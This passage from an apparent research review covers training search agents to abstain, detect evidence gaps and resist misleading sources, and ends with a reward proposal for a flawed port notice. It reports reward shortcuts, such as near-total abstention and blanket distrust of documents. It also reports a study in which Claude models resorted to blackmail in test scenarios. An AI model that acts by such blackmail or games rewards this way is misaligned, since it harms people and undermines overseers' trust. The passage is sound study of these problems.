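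With γ at 0.2, abstentions rose from 1.2 to 19.2 per cent of questions. Precision, the share of given answers that were right, rose from 55.9 to 66.2 per cent, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 55.2 to 52.9 per cent. Per 1,000 questions, the model gave about 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones. A fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining produced similar precision (64.9 per cent), but the model answered only 48.8 per cent of all questions correctly.

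Fixed rewards failed completely when the model was not first trained on demonstrations. A reward of 0.05 for abstaining led the model to abstain on 99.9 per cent of questions. Normalisation probably contributed, because Zhang and colleagues divided rewards by their standard deviation. In a group without a right answer, this gives a reward of 0.05 the same effect as a reward of 0.5.

AWA-RL had learned to abstain, but the released model never did so when Yang and colleagues tested it with the evidence missing. Its deference with eight false copies was 58.6 per cent. In one of the two test sets, 59.6 per cent of its runs with missing evidence ended with a request for a fifth search, one over the limit. The other runs ended in wrong guesses or hit the length limit. Doubling the number of searches allowed raised abstention only to 0.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had allowed 20 turns and supplied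 five passages per search instead of three, so the learned habit may depend on the training conditions. AWA-RL also had not been trained on deleted evidence or false copies.

*BAPO* (2026) takes a related approach, rewarding "I don't know" only when a group of attempts suggests the question is beyond the model. But a past success rate doesn't show whether the current search results are misleading. An agent that usually answers questions about Hearst correctly would get little encouragement to abstain when eight pages give 1890.

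### Training agents to see what is missing

Other methods reward an agent for recognising gaps in its evidence. In *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) have a model review its own search after it answers. It reads the search record in a fresh context, lists the facts the question requires, and decides whether it looked for all of them. If not, it gets the review as feedback and continues searching.

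The model earns a reward of 1 if a wrong answer becomes right or a right one stays right, loses 0.1 if a wrong answer stays wrong, and loses 2 if a right answer becomes wrong. Repeated reviews reduce the reward for the final answer, which encourages the model to search properly the first time. After training, the model works without the reviews.

The agent trained with this method, SARL, answered an average of 42.9 per cent of questions correctly across ten benchmarks, compared with 34.5 per cent for the best competing agent. Replacing the reviews with random verdicts lowered the score on a validation set from 55.5 to 41.2 per cent, so the gain doesn't come just from extra searches. Lee and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 judge sampled runs from each agent. The SARL agent recognised what it had found, recognised what was missing and answered correctly in 42 per cent of its runs, compared with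 24 per cent for Search-R1. But in 51 per cent of its runs, it failed to recognise what it had found, what was missing, or both. SARL took 2.3 times as long to train as Search-R1.

The review checks whether the model looked for each required fact, but not whether several pages have the same origin. An agent that finds eight pages giving 1890 could therefore judge its search complete, even if all eight copied the same source. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to source criticism by assigning separate agents to look for evidence against each proposed answer. These agents label the answer as rejected, surviving or uncertain and list what remains unchecked. The training rewards steps that disprove an unsupported answer or resolve a conflict, but a language model decides which steps qualify.

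In a puzzle, a program can determine exactly when an agent has enough evidence to answer. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on visual puzzles such as finding an object under one of four cups. At each step, a program calculates which answers the evidence still allows. It rewards the agent for continuing while several remain and for answering once only one does, with no extra reward for a lucky guess.

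Depending on the model and puzzle, untrained models guessed at 3 to 68 per cent of the steps where the evidence was insufficient and they had written that several answers were possible. Training reduced this to between 0.1 and 2.2 per cent. Across three benchmarks, the share of runs in which the agent answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8 to 51 per cent, from 0.4 to 12 per cent and from 36 to 74 per cent. At the same level of evidence, its answers were no more accurate than before, so the improvement came from stopping later. That supports Yang and colleagues' diagnosis, but no program can calculate which answers remain possible on the open web.

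*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different failure, in which an agent ignores what it retrieved and invents support for its answer. For every search, the system shows the agent two labelled texts, one with the search results and one with the model's own recollection. The agent states which it used and earns a reward if its answer matches that text. On a 3-billion-parameter model, 4.05 per cent of runs had invented support, compared with 16.08 per cent for Search-R1 and 6.75 per cent for a version of SOAR that labelled the texts but did not reward matching.

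The labels would help a user see whether a figure came from a web page or from the model's memory. They don't show whether the page is right, and Huang and colleagues leave the problem of deliberately planted misinformation to future work. An agent that copied 1890 from a false page and named the search results as its source would miss the reward for a correct answer but still earn the reward for matching its source.

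## Training on other flaws without teaching shortcuts

No published study appears to train research agents on the port notice's other flaws: wrong dates, bad arithmetic, hashes nobody can check and misleading official framing. *MetaResearcher* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes training agents among fabricated articles that imitate prestigious journals, some with only a few false paragraphs, but reports no results. The closest experiments train models on problems with missing facts, mistakes planted in their own reasoning, and evidence labeled with source ratings.

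### Training on planted gaps and errors

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained models on 120,000 problems that lack a fact needed for a unique answer. To make each one, a language model works out which facts the answer to a solvable problem depends on, removes or alters one of them, and rewrites the problem so that it looks complete. A filter then discards any problem that still has a unique answer. The trained model earns a reward that depends on how it handles the gap:

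| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 |
| Gives the answer as a formula containing the unknown | 0.6 |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 |
| Answers, stating the assumption it made | −0.3 |
| Invents the missing fact without saying so | −1.0 |

On 274 test problems that people had checked, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 after this training, compared with 48.7 when trained only to say "I don't know". Ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers to complete problems, made the model worse at noticing gaps, lowering its score from 22.8 to 8.7.

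In a shorter experiment, raising the share of flawed problems in the training data improved the handling of gaps but reduced accuracy on ordinary mathematics.

| Training problems with a gap (%) | Score on problems with gaps | School mathematics correct (%) | Competition mathematics correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.3 | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| 30 | 43.8 | 90.1 | 60.8 |
| 50 | 53.2 | 82.1 | 52.6 |

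The test used the same categories as the training reward and problems from the same generator, so part of the gain may come from the model's familiarity with both. The trained model also did better on two outside sets of unanswerable problems, but those scores used the same categories.

A model trained on planted errors can learn to recognise those but miss most natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on worked solutions to multiplication problems and small sudoku puzzles. One solution in five contained planted mistakes, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. In multiplication, Gemma 3 1B recognised 83 per cent of planted mistakes but only 20 per cent of the mistakes made by a model without this training. In sudoku, the corresponding figures for Qwen2.5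 were 94 and 8 per cent.

The planted mistakes were realistic. For Gemma, 99 per cent of a sample of natural multiplication errors appeared word for word among 10,000 planted ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context in a way that random planting doesn't reproduce. Their experiment concerned a model's own reasoning, where a natural error is one that a similar model was liable to make. A clerk's error in a notice may be easier for a model to spot.

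A model can also learn to object too often. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested methods for catching false assumptions in users' questions, including prompts, fact-checking steps and fine-tuning. Methods that caught more false assumptions generally did worse on sound questions. When Gemini 3 Flash checked assumptions about cancer with web search, it rejected 96 of 100 false ones but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. The researchers found false assumptions in about 13 per cent of a small sample of real questions. When they weighted their results to match that rate, simply answering the question worked best.

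*MM-VeriAgent* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also trained a model to give the right reason for its judgement. The agent classified posts as genuine or as having false text, a manipulated image, or an image that didn't match the text. It earned credit for its evidence only if it had identified the right kind of problem. With nine checking tools, its accuracy was 70.4 per cent, compared with 34.3 per cent for the original model. Some of that gain came from the tools and from demonstrations.

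*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* comes closest to source criticism. The paper turns a scoring guide into a small reward model that grades answers from 1 to 7. When sources conflict, an answer must weigh their authority, recency and internal consistency to get the top grade. Training a model on this reward alone, with a fixed set of retrieved pages, raised its average grade from a separate judge from 2.83 to 4.19. The reward doesn't check whether the answer is true, and the average doesn't show how much better the model became at handling internal consistency.

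### When a source label changes the verdict

Developers can also tell a model how reliable each source is. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed credibility-aware generation, an early attempt to train models to rely less on text from sources with low reliability ratings. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) examined which parts of a model's answer such ratings should affect.

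Researchers gave models a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its source and a label such as "high" or "low" trust. The model had to classify the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or being insufficient. It also had to report its confidence and whether further searching was needed, though no further search took place. The researchers then swapped the high and low labels, left the evidence and source names unchanged, and repeated the task. Under their rule, the model's confidence and its answer about further searching should change, but its verdict should not.

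The test covered 1,584 claims from three datasets. The table gives results for the main dataset, which has 984 real-world claims. The verdict columns count cases where the model was at least 70 per cent confident before or after the swap. The last two columns cover claims whose high labels all became low.

| Model | Verdict changed (%) | Switched between "supports" and "refutes" (%) | Change in confidence (points) | Change in requests to search (points) |
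|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6 | 1.2 | −6.6 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 8.9 | 1.9 | −7.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 4.2 | −11.0 | +11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | 15.0 | 2.6 | −12.4 | +17.3 |
| Veri-R1, an existing fact-checker | 20.3 | 2.6 | −14.3 | +17.6 |

Confidence and requests to search each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons across all the datasets and prompts. But the verdict changed too. When the label on a Facebook source went from low to high, a model switched from "supports" to "refutes" on the claim that mourners had not practised social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. Its confidence was 95 per cent both times. The second verdict was correct, but the evidence had not changed.

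A prompt that stated the rule usually made the problem worse. For the trained 4-billion-parameter model, the share of changed verdicts rose from 8.9 to 20.0 per cent. Nearly all of these verdicts switched to or from "insufficient evidence", probably because the prompt also advised against a firm verdict when only low-trust sources were available.

Reinforcement learning increased the effect in the 8-billion-parameter model in all six combinations of dataset and prompt, even though the labels were not part of the reward. The training data may have contributed, because the evidence refuted every training claim that had a low-trust source. That can't be the whole explanation, since the trained model switched between "supports" and "refutes" less often than before training. The increase came from switches to or from "insufficient evidence".

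Su and colleagues tried to fix this by training on each claim twice, once with its original labels and once with the labels swapped, keeping the correct verdict the same. For the smaller model, this reduced the share of verdicts that changed from 8.9 to 7.8 per cent in the main test, and by a clear margin in four of the six settings. Accuracy did not fall, and the model still adjusted its confidence and requests to search. The training also helped when the researchers removed the labels altogether, a case the model had not seen in training.

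Adding a reward for consistent verdicts gave a larger improvement on swapped labels (down to 7.3 per cent). But that version did worse than the simpler one when the researchers lowered each label by one level, a change not used in training. Rewards for paying attention to trust did not help either, although they seemed to in early trials with a single training run.

The fix had no detectable effect on the larger model, where the share of changed verdicts went from 15.0 to 14.7 per cent. It also did not reduce switches between "supports" and "refutes" at either size.

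Su and colleagues concede that other rules for using labels are defensible. For example, a system could abstain whenever it has only low-trust sources. Under that rule, many of the switches to "insufficient evidence" would be correct, and the fix would have achieved little. The odds calculation partly supports this rule, because a report from an unreliable source is weaker evidence. But making every source less reliable without changing the text can't turn evidence for a claim into evidence against it.

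For the port notice, official framing shouldn't affect whether an agent reports the mismatch, because 37 out of 412 is 9.0 per cent whoever publishes the figures. But the framing can reasonably affect whether the agent believes that inspectors counted 37 failures.

### Data that makes shortcuts fail

An agent trained only on flawed official notices could earn full marks by distrusting all of them. The table lists this shortcut and others, along with proposed documents on which each would give the wrong answer.

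| Shortcut | Training document that makes it fail | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust every official document | A sound notice from the Office of Port Statistics | Answer 9.0 per cent without a warning |
| Trust every official document | The same notice with 11 per cent | Report the mismatch |
| Reject every claim in a flawed document | A notice with the wrong weekday, whose counts match the inspection log | Answer 9.0 per cent, citing the log, and put the weekday in a note |
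| Flag every hash | A notice whose hash matches the attached file | Report no problem with the hash |
| Treat an uncheckable hash as a sign of forgery | A notice with a well-formed hash, no file and correct figures | Answer 9.0 per cent and say, if relevant, that nobody can check the hash |
| Recognise the generator's style | A sound copy that the same model has rewritten | Answer without a warning |

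The collection as a whole also has to be balanced. If most of its official notices are flawed, an agent will still be rewarded on average for distrusting them, even if a few sound ones are added. *DeepStress* (2026) avoids this problem in a test of search agents by setting a page's apparent trustworthiness and its factual accuracy separately. A developer could use the same approach to create sound and flawed versions of both official notices and forum posts. The collection should also include correct 32-character MD5 hashes, or an agent might learn to flag any hash that doesn't have 64 characters.

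Style is harder to control. The researchers behind the reward model with seven grades added documents to real search results, and worried that a model could recognise the additions. They matched the added pages to the others, inserted them at random positions, renumbered all the pages, and added the same number for every type of example. *ContraVis* (2026), which plants contradictions in contracts, keeps a contradiction only if one model confirms the conflict and another finds that the new text doesn't make the paragraph much less natural. Experts then review the result.

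Even matched copies may not prevent shortcuts. EchoSpec's true and false pages differed mainly in the answer, yet the agent did worse on pages from a model it had not trained on. A developer who uses several generators can therefore keep one for testing only. Training can also end with natural mistakes. In *CECOR* (2026), a model first learns to correct synthetic factual errors, then trains on real false claims with reinforcement learning. For official notices, a developer could use documents whose publishers later issued corrections.

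Some planted flaws may not be real flaws. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) had two experts look for contradictions in documents that a language model had altered. They found one in only 17 of 40 documents meant to contain a conditional contradiction, the subtlest type. The researchers take this as a sign that the contradictions were hard to see, but some may not have been real, and training on those would reward false alarms.

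Flawed documents can also teach a model their false claims. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on documents with a warning that they were false still became more likely to believe them, even though the models understood the warning when asked. A developer can lower this risk by training the agent to predict only its own searches and answers, not the documents' text. Li and colleagues excluded the text that their tools returned from training in this way, and Wu and colleagues excluded planted mistakes.

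### A reward for the port notice and its sound copy

The following reward is an untested proposal. It uses the version of the notice that gives 37 of 412 as 11 per cent, and its sound copy. The inspection log is not available. *F* is the penalty for a false alarm.

| What the agent does | Flawed copy | Sound copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a failure rate without a warning | −1 | 1 |
| Reports that the percentage doesn't match the counts | 1 | 1 − *F* |
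| Gives no rate and reports no flaw | 0 | 0 |

On the flawed copy, the agent loses a point whether it repeats 11 or writes 9.0 without comment, because it doesn't know which number is wrong. The second row for the sound copy assumes that the agent also gives the correct rate.

Suppose one agent reports a mismatch in every notice and a second never reports one. A third does the division, catches 80 per cent of the flaws and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound copies. When it reports no mismatch, it gives a rate. The table shows the average reward for each agent.

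| Flawed share of training documents | Penalty *F* | Always reports a mismatch | Checks | Never reports one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Half | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Half | 5 | −1.50 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| One in ten | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| One in ten | 1 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| One in ten | 5 | −3.50 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Without a penalty for false alarms, the best policy is to report a mismatch every time. With a penalty of 1, checking is best in both mixes. With a penalty of 5 and few flawed documents, the best policy is never to report a mismatch, because the penalties for the checking agent's occasional false alarms outweigh the rewards for the flaws it catches.

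The penalty also determines how sure an agent should be before it reports a mismatch. If it puts the probability of a real mismatch at *q*, reporting it earns *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *F*) on average, while giving a rate without a warning earns −*q* + (1 − *q*). Reporting is therefore better when

*q* > *F*/(2 + *F*).

The threshold is 33 per cent with a penalty of 1 and 71 per cent with a penalty of 5.

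If attempts at the sound copy differ only in whether they raise a false alarm, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel *F*, so the developer would need to leave that step out. Yang and colleagues found the same problem with EchoSpec's penalty. As in EchoSpec, training would also have to start with demonstrations. These would show a warning on the flawed copy and a plain answer on the sound one.

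### Transfer to flaws outside the training data

Better scores on port notices wouldn't show that an agent had learned to check documents in general. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution, although it covers the conduct of Anthropic's Claude models rather than source checking. Its test put a model in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail.

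Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 situations similar to those in the test, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced misconduct on the test from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, misconduct fell to about 3 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, so the improved score was a poor predictor of the model's behaviour elsewhere.

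Training on a less similar set of examples, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked better. It produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in an older version of the audits. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that explaining the principles behind good behaviour can be more effective than demonstrating the behaviour alone.

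The equivalent for source checking would be conversations in which a user asks whether to rely on a report whose summary disagrees with its tables, and the model explains what to compare and why the difference matters. Nobody appears to have tested whether training on such conversations would make an agent check documents during its own research.

A developer could measure transfer by training on three of the four types of flaw (dates, arithmetic, hashes and citation loops) and testing on the fourth, leaving out each type in turn. The test should use new stories and a generator not used in training. If an agent trained on dates, hashes and citation loops caught more wrong percentages than before, without raising more false alarms on sound copies, it would have learned something more general than a list of known flaws.
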